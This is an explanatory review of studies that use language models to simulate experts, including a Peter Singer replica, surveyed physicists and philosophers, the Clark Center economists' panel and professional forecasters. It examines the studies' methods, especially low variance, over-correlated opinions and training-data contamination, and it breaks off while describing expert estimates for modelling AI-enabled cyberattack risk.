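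Singer and the replica had a more interesting disagreement about whether scientists should stop experimenting on roundworms if the worms might be sentient. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, the philosopher Matti Häyry (2025) recounts interviewing the replica, which first defended the research because the harm was tiny and the potential benefits were huge. Häyry gently argued for caution where sentience is uncertain, and the replica gradually came to agree. Singer himself did not agree, objecting that we don't ban people from making bad smells in public, so it would be odd to ban exposing worms to them, and that science can't progress without trade-offs.

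Häyry asks whether the replica was right about where Singer's published work leads, and whether Singer or his published work should be the final authority. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, replies that he can always say his earlier writings were mistaken and explain why, and that anyone who finds his reasons weak can prefer the replica's answer. He adds that the replica makes shifts in his views easier to see. This seems a sensible way to handle such a conflict, but it requires a living subject who is willing to explain himself.

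But the replica may have changed its answer for reasons unrelated to Singer's work. Ghose had instructed it to be friendly, and models playing historical figures often drop the figure's beliefs after one mild challenge. An interviewer could easily test this by pressing just as gently in the other direction, for instance by stressing the medical value of the experiments. If the replica came around to that too, its answers would reflect the interviewer's pressure more than Singer's views.

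Overall, Singer found nothing that the replica "gets really wrong", except that it is less confrontational than he is. But he was judging an interview in which the replica ended up close to a conclusion he rejects, so a subject's general approval can hide disagreement on the point a user asked about. He had also helped release the replica, and he was commenting informally rather than scoring its answers.

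Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, used much more formal grading, but it measured the quality of the replicas' work rather than its likeness to what the scholars would have written. They built replicas of two scholars of cultural heritage from their publications, without asking for their consent, and ran them on GPT-5.4. Three senior academics graded the replicas' peer reviews, comments on a doctoral proposal and lecture scripts, and placed both replicas at or above the level of senior lecturer at an Australian university. A good review of a manuscript may still be nothing like the one the scholar would have written. The graders described the two replicas differently, one as stronger at policing concepts and the other at turning ideas into research designs, which suggests that the publications shaped the output. Deng and Liu say that ordinary chatbots failed the same tasks, but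 that is their own judgment and they give no scores for it. One of the two scholars inspected the replica in a face-to-face discussion, but the paper doesn't report what that scholar thought of it.

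## Simulated philosophers and physicists

A replica such as Dennett's imitates one person, but a simulation of a whole profession also has to reproduce how its members disagree. Philosophers and physicists make good test cases because researchers have surveyed hundreds of them on questions with no agreed answer.

### One simulated respondent for each real one

*Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism* (Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber, 2021) surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. Scientific realism is the view that successful science gives a roughly true picture of the world, including things too small to see. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for prediction. Participants rated 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). Fourteen statements, such as "Electrons exist", favored realism, and eight opposed it. The other eight, such as one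 in favor of building a bigger particle collider, fit either view.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, simulated each of the 535 survey participants. A physicist's prompt gave their field, their years of research, whether their work was theoretical or experimental, and whether it was basic or applied. A philosopher's prompt gave the position they had chosen in the realism debate. Each simulated person rated all 30 statements in a single reply. The main runs used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released before the survey results came out, so the model probably wasn't recalling them.

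| Difference between real and simulated people, in points | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between their mean ratings | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Largest gap on one statement | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| How much less the simulated ratings varied (standard deviation) | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| How much less realist the simulated people were | 7.7 | 5.6 |

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the real and simulated populations' views are very similar, and that a human judge would probably fail to tell them apart. They point out that the ranges of the two groups' answers overlap on every statement. But the real answers vary so much that an overlap is almost guaranteed. If physicists average 50 on a statement with a standard deviation of 30, their range runs from 20 to 80, and nearly any simulated average would fall inside it.

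A simulation can also match the experts' average while missing their disagreement. One statement was that physical theories reveal nothing hidden about nature and are only instruments. Physicists gave it an average of 46, but when Henne and colleagues sorted them into five groups with similar answers, one group of 101 averaged 18 and another of 65 averaged 79. A simulation in which every physicist answered 46 would match the average exactly but contain neither group. The actual simulation had a milder form of this problem. On most statements, its answers formed a bell shape around the average, while the real ones spread across the scale or piled up at one end. A judge might well mistake a single simulated answer for a real one, but with both full sets of answers could look for the set with fewer strong opinions.

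### How good is a gap of 8.4 points?

Very crude guesses also get fairly close. Answering 50 to every statement would miss Henne and colleagues' averages for physicists by a mean of 17.8 points. Answering 75 to realist statements, 25 to instrumentalist ones and 50 to the rest would miss by 11.7. The model did better than both, so its answers do reflect some information about what physicists tend to think.

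It's unclear whether the personas helped GPT-3.5 come that close. The main paper doesn't report a baseline without personas, and the physicist prompts contained little that could have helped. Henne and colleagues found that physicists' realism was unrelated to their field or to whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied, and only weakly correlated with seniority (0.26). GPT-3.5 might have come just as close if the prompt had said only "a physicist" or had included no persona.

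The closest thing to the missing comparison is a test by the philosopher David Freeborn, who gave several models the PhilPapers Survey, a large survey of professional philosophers. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. This doesn't show how closely GPT-3.5 would have matched physicists without a persona, but it suggests that models bring fairly uniform philosophical views of their own to the role.

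The simulation got the order of the professions right, with physicists more realist than philosophers. But on the 100-point realism scale, the simulated groups differed by 2.3 points and the real ones by 4.3. Both simulated groups were also less realist than their real counterparts. The simulated physicists scored about 61, lower than even the real philosophers, who scored 64.5.

Newer models did no better, with average gaps of 8.6 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano, though the latter is a small model.

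Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the simulated people more coherent and suggested, as a provocation, that machines may be better philosophers. Their coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of a person's ratings across the realist and instrumentalist statements, so someone who answered 50 to everything would get the highest possible score. The model tended to avoid expressing strong opinions, and its higher score may reflect this tendency more than careful thought.

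### Opinions that are too tightly linked

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, studied how philosophers' answers to different questions relate to one another. They collected the PhilPapers answers of 277 philosophers with public profiles, and prompted models with each philosopher's university, doctorate, specializations and interests. They tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a version of one of the six that they had trained further.

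As in simulated public surveys, the models' answers varied too little. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance within a question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the simulated ones. This is partly because the researchers had the models always give their most likely answer.

The more distinctive problem is over-correlation. Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers are physicalists, who think that the mind is entirely physical, and 60 are atheists:

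| Combination of views | Real philosophers | Simulated philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist and atheist | 48 | 60 |
| Physicalist but not atheist | 12 | 0 |
| Atheist but not physicalist | 12 | 0 |
| Neither | 28 | 40 |

Both columns contain 60 physicalists and 60 atheists, so checking the totals for each question would not reveal a problem. But the correlation between the two views rises from 0.5 in the first column to 1 in the second, which has none of the 24 philosophers with mixed views. These numbers are invented, though Shi and Haupt report a real correlation of about 0.52 between the two views.

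In their data, the six main dimensions of disagreement accounted for 22.4% of the variation among real philosophers and 28% to 34% among simulated ones, so the simulated philosophers' opinions were easier to summarize with a few tendencies. The simulations also mostly failed to reproduce which answers went together among real philosophers. The correlations between the real and simulated patterns were only 0.04 to 0.16. Noise must account for part of the mismatch, because real philosophers skipped most questions and only about 53 answered a typical one.

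Shi and Haupt attribute some of the over-correlation to stereotypes about specialists. The biological view of personal identity holds that a person lasts as long as the same living organism does. GPT-5.1 assigned this view almost entirely according to whether a philosopher specialized in the philosophy of biology (a correlation of 0.93). The full PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers shows no significant link between the specialty and the view, so the model may have matched the word "biology" to "biological". Other stereotypes are accurate. About 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept theism, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that link. The sample of 277 has fewer than five specialists for some of the disputed cases, so the evidence for false links comes mainly from the larger survey.

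### Training on real philosophers' preferences

Shi and Haupt tried to correct one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

1. Take a real philosopher's answer to a question, such as "accept physicalism", as the better answer.
2. Reverse it to get the worse answer, "reject physicalism".
3. Adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the original model.
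4. Repeat for 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers.

The training cut the distance between the model and the human pattern in the overall strength of the links between questions by 60%. The model's match with the human pattern on which questions were linked hardly improved, rising from 0.064 to 0.083. The training also made the answers less varied, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher now gave the same answer.

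Shi and Haupt suggest several possible reasons, including too little data and a training objective that favors one "correct" answer. The mathematics of DPO supports the second. For each pair, the training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × m)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), β is a constant, here 0.1, and m measures how far the model has shifted toward the better answer:

m = log(new odds of better over worse answer) − log(original odds)

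Suppose 70% of the philosophers who fit a profile accept a view and 30% reject it. The average loss is lowest when σ(β × m) is 0.7 for the majority answer, which requires m to be about 8.5. That multiplies the original odds by about 4,800, so a model that began evenly divided would give the majority answer almost every time. The training was short and probably stopped well before this point, but it pushed the model toward unanimity. The training data also came from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which lacked explicit demographic details, and this would have made it harder for the model to learn which philosophers dissent.

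### Giving simulated people stable quirks

An easier way to weaken the links between opinions is to make the answers more random, for instance by telling the model to avoid stereotypes or by sampling less likely answers. But Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, show that simulated people then answer less consistently than real people. When real people answered the same political questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time, while simulated people switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time with these methods. The simulated population had more mixed views partly because of this inconsistency.

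Their alternative, published in November 2026, gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party:

1. Draw at random how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about each of six values, and how they differ from their party on each issue. One simulated Democrat is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate but noticeably more liberal on banks. People who follow politics less get more of these differences, in line with research on real voters.
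2. Increase the probability of the person's likeliest answers, so that they answer consistently when asked again.
3. Adjust the answers so that the totals match published survey results, overall or for each party.

Bang and colleagues tested their method with two open models on three American surveys. Without it, simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 3.2 times as strongly correlated as real people's. When they compared methods at nearly human levels of consistency, theirs reproduced the correlations best in all six cases. In the main test, its error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real people. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies helped much less, so longer prompts don't explain the gain.

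Results for the much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed. Its simulated people started with the most tightly linked opinions, at 4.6 times the human level. However, the model answered all the questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. The new method helped when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but did worse than an alternative when they matched each party's totals.

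Bang and colleagues did not try the method on experts. Adapting it to philosophers would require a starting point for the differences other than political party, perhaps specialization or school of thought. It would also require real totals to match, which exist for the PhilPapers questions but not for experts' reactions to a proposal that nobody has seen yet.

### Where unexpected objections come from

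People with unusual combinations of views matter most when a user wants criticism. Suppose an author argues that physicalism leads to atheism and asks a panel for objections. In the invented example, 12 of the 60 real physicalists are not atheists. They are probably the most useful critics, because they accept the author's premise and must object to a later step. The simulated panel has no physicalists who aren't atheists. Its only dissenters reject physicalism itself, an objection the author surely expects.

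Real physicists often hold combinations like this. One of Henne and colleagues' five groups, with 79 members, strongly agreed that our best theories are at least approximately true (88 out of 100), but leaned toward the view that when a classical and a quantum model both explain something, neither is closer to the truth (61). Another group of 65 agreed on average that theories are only instruments, and also that they are getting closer to the real nature of the electron. The two groups included more than a third of the physicists, but only 24 of the 151 philosophers resembled either one. A model that learned the realism debate mainly from philosophers' writing would have had few examples of people arguing for such views. Popular science may not help much either, since the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) found physicists more divided on many foundational questions than popular accounts often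 imply.

A user can ask for a particular combination of views, such as a physicalist who believes in God, but only after thinking of it. Random differences like those Bang and colleagues used might produce combinations the user would never have requested, and for brainstorming it wouldn't matter whether the totals were right. The quality of the objection would still depend on how well the model worked out why someone might hold those views together.

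## Simulated economists and a panel of leading economists

The surveys of philosophers and physicists were taken once or twice, but a panel of leading economists has been voting on statements about the economy since 2011. The Clark Center, part of Chicago's Booth business school, regularly polls more than 80 economists, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. A typical statement is that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labor-intensive services such as education more expensive. Panelists choose one of five votes from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or give no opinion, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The center publishes each panelist's votes by name, so researchers have a long record to compare with models' answers, though that record may be in the models' training data.

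In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of the panel's statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared the models' answers with 45,983 answers from 179 economists. Every model received the same expert label, "You are an expert academic economist", and had to choose one of the five votes, explain it in a sentence or two and rate its confidence.

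### Matching the most common vote

A model scored a match when it chose the panel's most common vote. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, at 64.6%, and Grok 4.1 did worst, at 45.2%. The average was about 58%.

Individual economists matched the panel's most common vote only 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models outscored them. The scoring rewards siding with the majority, as in the example of the ten experts, so the higher scores don't make the models better economists.

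The study has no baseline without a persona, so it's unclear whether the persona changed the models' answers. It also doesn't report how a program that always answered "agree" would score. Such a program could do fairly well, because "agree" is the economists' most common vote overall. The models' near-match rates would then look less impressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of the panel's most common vote on a question 96.6% of the time, but 82% of the economists' individual votes are within one step of "agree".

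The models' votes were distributed quite differently from the economists'. The published comparison counts abstentions among the economists' answers, although the models had no option to abstain, so the fairer comparison is with the economists who voted:

| Vote | Economists, all answers | Economists who voted | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
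| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

With this correction, the models chose "agree" about one and a half times as often as the economists did, compared with nearly twice as often in the published figures. They chose "uncertain" half as often as the economists did.

The near absence of "strongly agree" partly comes from comparing a model's single answer with the votes of many economists. If 50% of the panel agrees and 30% strongly agrees, the best single answer is "agree", so even a perfect model would choose "strongly agree" less often than the economists do. It would still choose "strongly agree" sometimes, because that is sometimes the panel's median vote. In one poll published by the Clark Center, for example, the median economist strongly agreed that staff cuts and other changes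 at US statistical agencies would make government data substantially less reliable.

### Contested questions

The models matched the panel less often on statements from after 2019, mainly because the economists were more divided on them. Gürdal and Torul tested whether the drop arose because the models' training data contained less about recent events. They related the models' average error, measured in steps from the most common vote, to the year of the statement, and found that error rose by 0.007 steps per year. When they accounted for how widely the economists' votes were spread and how many were "uncertain", the year effect shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

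The year effect was small, at about 0.1 steps over 14 years. Disagreement mattered more, but the two together explained only about 9% of the variation in error.

Some of the models' trouble with contested statements comes from the scoring. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, describe a statement that fracking would make US industry more competitive and significantly increase exports. The panel divided almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and uncertainty. About a third of the panel would share a model's answer whichever it chose, but only the most common answer could count as a match. Individual economists also match the most common answer less often when the panel is split, so a fairer test would be whether the models' scores fall faster than theirs.

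*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) still suggests that the problem is real. Lee, Yun and colleagues asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. They counted an effect as contested if supporters of markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Proprietary models correctly predicted 60.8% of the contested effects and 74.5% of the others, and open models showed a similar gap. Other language models classified the effects as contested or not, but two economics professors who checked a sample accepted more than 93% of the labels.

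The most likely explanation is that contested questions have less research behind them. Gordon and Dahl found that the panel was close to full consensus where the academic literature was large, and that disagreement and uncertainty were much more common where it was small. A small literature gives a model less to learn from and economists less reason to agree, and the panel data can't separate these two effects.

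Value judgments probably add to the difficulty. Every model matched the panel 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points less often on statements about what should happen than on statements about what is true.

### Testing for recall at the training cutoff

If a model's matches come from recalling published votes, its errors should jump for statements published after its training data ended. Gürdal and Torul looked for such a jump in two older models, which had the longest record of later statements:

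1. Take the statements from a year and a half before the model's cutoff to a year and a half after it.
2. Fit one line to the errors before the cutoff and another to the errors after it.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 steps (p = 0.028), which fits the recall explanation. Claude 3 Haiku's error showed no sign of a jump (a change of −0.053, p = 0.664).

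Gürdal and Torul interpret this as a difference between types of model, but acknowledge that a null result doesn't prove that Haiku can handle new questions. The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks, because Haiku's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.29 to +0.19, so the test could easily have missed a moderate jump. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.09.

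The test also assumes that nothing else about the statements changed at the cutoff. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives August 2023 as Haiku's cutoff, so its comparison runs from early 2022 to early 2025, when economic questions changed a lot. Checking whether models with later cutoffs also did worse on the same statements would help rule out this explanation for a drop in performance. The dates are also puzzling because Google Cloud lists September 2025 as the retirement date of the last version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the study includes statements up to January 2026 and doesn't report when it collected that model's answers.

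Contamination is a bigger concern for the newer models because almost no statements came after their training cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so nearly the whole 14-year record could have been in its training data. The model's 58.9% match rate may reflect economic judgment, recall of the votes, or both.

### Scoring the reasoning separately from the vote

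Models may avoid "strongly agree" because of how they use rating scales, even when they express a strong view. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, found a similar pattern with simulated consumers. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Maier and colleagues then had the models write a short answer instead, and converted the text to a rating. For GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between the simulated and real distributions of ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical.

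Gürdal and Torul adapted the method to the economists' panel. For each statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications, one for each vote. The researchers then used an embedding model to measure how similar each tested model's own explanation was to each sample. They converted the five similarities, s₁ to s₅, into probabilities:

probability of vote k = exp(sₖ / 0.01) / (exp(s₁ / 0.01) + … + exp(s₅ / 0.01))

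Dividing by 0.01 makes the result very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If an explanation has a similarity of 0.76 to the "agree" sample and 0.75 to the "strongly agree" sample, "agree" is 2.7 times as likely as "strongly agree". With a gap of 0.02, it is 7.4 times as likely.

Scored this way, the models' reasoning implied an average probability of 22.3% for "strongly agree", although the models almost never voted for it. The average for "strongly disagree" was 13.9%, but it received only 2.7% of the votes. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning expresses stronger opinions than their votes do, and that post-training probably suppresses the extreme votes.

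Measurement error could produce much of the same pattern. A method that couldn't distinguish the five positions would give each about 20% on average, and the actual averages ranged from 13.9% to 24.2%. The scored reasoning also matched the panel's most common vote only 28.5% to 38.3% of the time, far less often than the models' votes did. But it correlated with the economists' average vote (0.30 to 0.57), so it contains some information.

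Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a version of the method on 69 short survey answers whose intended ratings were known. It recovered the exact rating 77% of the time with the embedding model that Gürdal and Torul used, and 65% to 67% of the time with another. One difficulty is that opposite opinions on the same subject get similar scores. Economic justifications are probably harder to score than customer feedback. "Tariffs raise prices for consumers" is an equally good reason to agree or strongly agree that tariffs are harmful, so the text may not contain the difference that the method is meant to measure.

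### Which economists the models resemble

Economists sometimes divide their profession into a market-oriented "freshwater" school, associated with Chicago, and a "saltwater" school at coastal universities that is friendlier to government intervention. Gürdal and Torul tested which economists' answers each model was more likely to match on the same statement. They counted Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned furthest toward freshwater among the five models they report in detail. It was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match freshwater economists, and 1.9 points more likely to match saltwater ones, than to match economists from other institutions. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1.8 and 1.9. The freshwater figure was larger in 10 of the 15 models.

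These differences are small enough that abstentions could matter. The analysis includes abstentions among its 45,983 answers, and an abstention can't match any model's vote. Suppose a model matches 55% of the votes cast in each of two groups, but one group abstains 14% of the time and the other 18%. The model will then appear to match the first group 2.2 percentage points more often. The same problem affects the study's finding that most models match Nobel laureates slightly more often than other panelists. An economist's employer is also a rough guide to their views. Gordon and Dahl found no tendency for panelists from the same department to vote alike, though Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, cite later research that found an ideological divide within the panel.

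The study's abstract attributes the market-oriented lean to the models' reasoning, but the results show that lean only in the votes, and the reasoning leaned the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulate three real economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 statements where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly disagreed, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to Acemoglu's. Because both men were simulated, this result may reflect how Sonnet 4.6 portrays them more than their actual views.

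Other studies have also found that models lean toward intervention. Lee and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 models were more accurate when the published result matched what supporters of intervention would expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three exceptions, which fits its freshwater lean in the panel study. In *Left Leaning Models* (2025), Chupilkin had GPT-4o mini score economic policies from 0 to 100 based on their forecast effects. High unemployment lowered the score by 16 points and high inequality by 14, while high growth raised it by only 3. Those weights depend partly on the sizes of the changes he chose, but four other models also gave unemployment the most weight.

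The lean therefore seems to depend on the model and on what researchers measure. A user who wants a market-oriented critique of a policy should probably ask for one explicitly, since just asking the model to play an economist doesn't reliably produce either school's view.

### Overconfidence

The models rated their confidence at 7.47 out of 10 on average, and the economists rated theirs at 5.78. Grok 4.1 was the extreme case, with an average confidence of 8.4 and a match rate of 45.2%. GPT-5.2 was much closer to the economists, with an average confidence of 6.7 and a match rate of 63.6%.

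Treating a confidence of 8 as an 80% chance of matching the majority is a questionable way to judge experts, because an economist can be sure of a view while knowing that most colleagues reject it. Gürdal and Torul found that the most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones. By a standard measure of the gap between confidence and match rate, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists, mostly because the models did well on settled statements.

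A more useful test is whether confidence falls when a question is contested. Kozlowski and Van Gunten found that the panel's economists were generally less confident on controversial questions, but those with consistently ideological views were more confident on questions about markets and government. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10 for each one-step increase in the spread of the economists' votes, while Grok 4.1's fell by 0.7.

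Confidence was also a poor guide to whether a model's answer matched the panel's. Models were at most 0.57 points more confident when they matched the panel than when they didn't, and for Claude 3 Haiku the difference was 0.01. For a few models, confidence was more informative than these small differences suggest. With Grok 4, for example, each extra point of confidence went with a match rate about 12 percentage points higher.

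### Fifteen models as a panel

Two models gave the same vote 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most contested third of the statements, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company, so using models from several companies does little to reproduce the disagreement on a real panel.

The study's design contributes to the high agreement among the models. Gürdal and Torul ran every model at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely continuation each time. They also used a single prompt, and other wordings might have produced more variety. Fifteen models that always predicted the panel's most common vote would agree with each other 100% of the time, so high agreement is a fault only if someone wants the models to represent the range of opinion. The study turned off extended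 reasoning except in two DeepSeek models that always use it. Those two scored below average, so there is no sign that more reasoning would have brought the votes closer to the panel's.

Asking a model what share of the panel voted each way would better test whether it understands the profession. In surveys of the public, asking for shares worked better than simulating individuals. The Clark Center's next poll would provide answers that aren't in any model's training data.

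## Simulated forecasters and risk estimates

Researchers can test a simulated forecast for fidelity by comparing it with what the real forecasters predicted, and for accuracy by comparing it with what later happened. The economists' votes on policy statements allowed only a test of fidelity.

### Personas built from real forecasters

Each quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about 30 to 40 professional forecasters to predict US growth, inflation, unemployment and other quantities. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) built personas from the participants' education, employers, job titles and locations, which they collected from public sources such as LinkedIn. They gave GPT-4o mini a persona, the economic data available at the time, and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and asked it to forecast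 the same quantities for the current quarter and the next four.

The simulated panel often had smaller errors than the real one, especially at longer horizons and for GDP and unemployment. Hansen and colleagues then removed one input at a time. Accuracy fell drastically without the past median forecasts and significantly without the economic data, but only slightly without the personas.

They explain the value of the past forecasts with a simple description of the outcome y:

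y = f(x, z) + ε

Here x is public data, z is what forecasters know but can't easily put into numbers, such as private insights and intuition, and ε is unpredictable. A language model has x but not z, though last quarter's human forecasts contain some of z. The simulated panel is therefore partly an update of the real panel's last forecast, and it would probably become less accurate if the survey stopped. The natural baseline is a program that repeats last quarter's median, because a simulation that is no more accurate than that adds nothing to the survey.

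### 2,368 personas with nearly the same forecast

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, ran a similar test on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They started from a public collection of about 370 million synthetic descriptions of people and kept 2,368 that described specialists in euro-area monetary policy. GPT-4o played each specialist in 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. Its prompt also included the central bank's latest press release and current economic figures.

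The table shows the average error of each panel's median forecast up to 2023, and the typical standard deviation of the forecasts within each panel. All figures are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Error, simulated | Error, human | Spread, simulated | Spread, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.243 |
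| GDP growth, current year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.262 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.194 |

The real and simulated panels were about equally accurate overall. Neither was consistently better in the six rounds after the model's training data ended, though six rounds are too few to draw a firm conclusion. But the real forecasters disagreed with one another four to six times as much as the simulated ones did. For most quantities, at least half of the 2,368 personas gave exactly the same number in a typical round. A central bank that relied on the simulated panel would get a good central forecast but would be badly misled about how certain that forecast was.

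Iadisernia and Camassa also collected 100 forecasts per round without a persona. The average error with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

The two studies disagree about the value of personas less than it seems, because Hansen and colleagues found only a slight benefit. Their personas also contained more useful information, including the names and employers of people on the actual panel, and a name might lead a model to recall what that person has published. Iadisernia and Camassa removed every description that named a real person and used another model to reject any persona that expressed an opinion, such as being "skeptical of" a policy or "optimistic about" growth. The remaining personas were neutral specialists in the same subject with little reason to disagree, so the filter may also explain some of the missing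 spread.

Neither study could test whether a persona brings a forecast closer to the one made by the person described, because the Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts without names and the European personas don't correspond to anyone on the panel.

### Predicting individual finance chiefs

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) tests whether GPT-5.4 can predict how individual chief financial officers answered a survey. Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks run the survey every quarter and record who gave each answer. For each of 6,075 answers from public companies between 2002 and 2025, the model played the person who gave it and predicted how optimistic that person had been about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Whether the optimism was justified didn't matter, so the test measures only fidelity.

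The full prompt described the company, allowed the model to search the web and listed up to 12 of the person's earlier answers. In one sample prompt, these were 55, 58 and 60. The researchers then tried different combinations of inputs on the same 3,594 answers:

| Information given to the model | Variation in real answers explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | about 10% |
| Company profile and web search | about 10% |
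| Person's past answers | 31% |
| Past answers and company profile | 36% |
| All of these | 38% |

As with the agents built from interviews, information close to the question helped far more than a general description. Past answers also restored most of the disagreement between respondents. Within a quarter, the predictions varied 90% as much as the real answers for people who had answered before, and 26% as much for people taking the survey for the first time. Graham and colleagues observe that Hansen and colleagues' simulated forecasts, which were made without any individual's past answers, were also visibly more concentrated than the real ones in most cases.

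A model could get much of this fit by repeating a person's last answer. When Graham and colleagues controlled for that answer, the model's prediction still added information. It also helped predict when people would be more optimistic than usual, though less strongly. But the model had seen up to 12 answers, so some of its advantage may have come from averaging them. A plain average of the past answers would be a harder baseline to beat.

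The simulation was much worse at predicting the revenue growth that finance chiefs expected at their own companies, explaining about 7% of the variation. Finance chiefs know about pending orders and internal costs that a model can't look up. The method is also of little use for companies that have never taken part in the survey.

### Telling a model to ignore later events

Hansen et al. and Graham et al. both told the model to use only information from before the survey date. This is a weak guard against contamination because the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The model also has no reliable record of when each fact became known. A model forecasting as of mid-2008 may avoid mentioning the coming bank failures and still predict lower growth than real forecasters did, because most of what people have written about 2008 describes a crisis.

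Researchers' checks mostly catch cruder leaks. Hansen and colleagues asked their model directly for past economic figures, and its errors averaged 16 times those in its forecasts for the current quarter. The forecasts therefore probably didn't reproduce exact figures from the training data, but they could still have drawn on the general fact that inflation rose sharply in 2021. Graham and colleagues looked at the survey from early 2020, with a cutoff of February 14, and found that the simulated finance chiefs were no gloomier than in the quarters before. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a single quarter, and the pandemic is so famous that a model can easily identify it as something to leave out.

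Hindsight makes a simulation look better than it is in a test of accuracy, but it will often make it look worse in a test of fidelity, since the real finance chiefs didn't know what was coming. The individual answers to the finance survey have also never been public, so the model couldn't have recalled them, although it might have remembered the general mood of the time. Leaked knowledge is therefore a much bigger problem for the claim that simulated forecasters beat real ones between 1999 and 2023 than for the results on finance chiefs.

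A better guard is to use events from after the training data ended, as Hansen and colleagues did with forecasts for 2024, or to compare errors before and after the cutoff, as in the test on the economists' panel. Researchers can also train a separate model on text from each period, though this takes a lot of computing power. The simplest solution is to record the simulated forecasts before anybody knows the outcome.

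### Filling in the numbers of a risk model

Some forecasts concern events that researchers hope will never happen. People who model the risks of AI want to know, for instance, how much more damage criminals could do with a better AI system. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, studied nine kinds of cyberattack and split the expected yearly damage from each into four factors:

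expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Experts have to estimate how each factor changes with the ability of the AI that the attackers use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, gives a typical question: if a certain task is the hardest coding task an AI can solve, how likely is a crime group with full access to that AI to develop a certain type of malware? A single model of ransomware attacks has ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert would have to give 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios.

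The human experts followed a version of the Delphi method, in which people make estimates separately, discuss their reasoning and then revise. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between.

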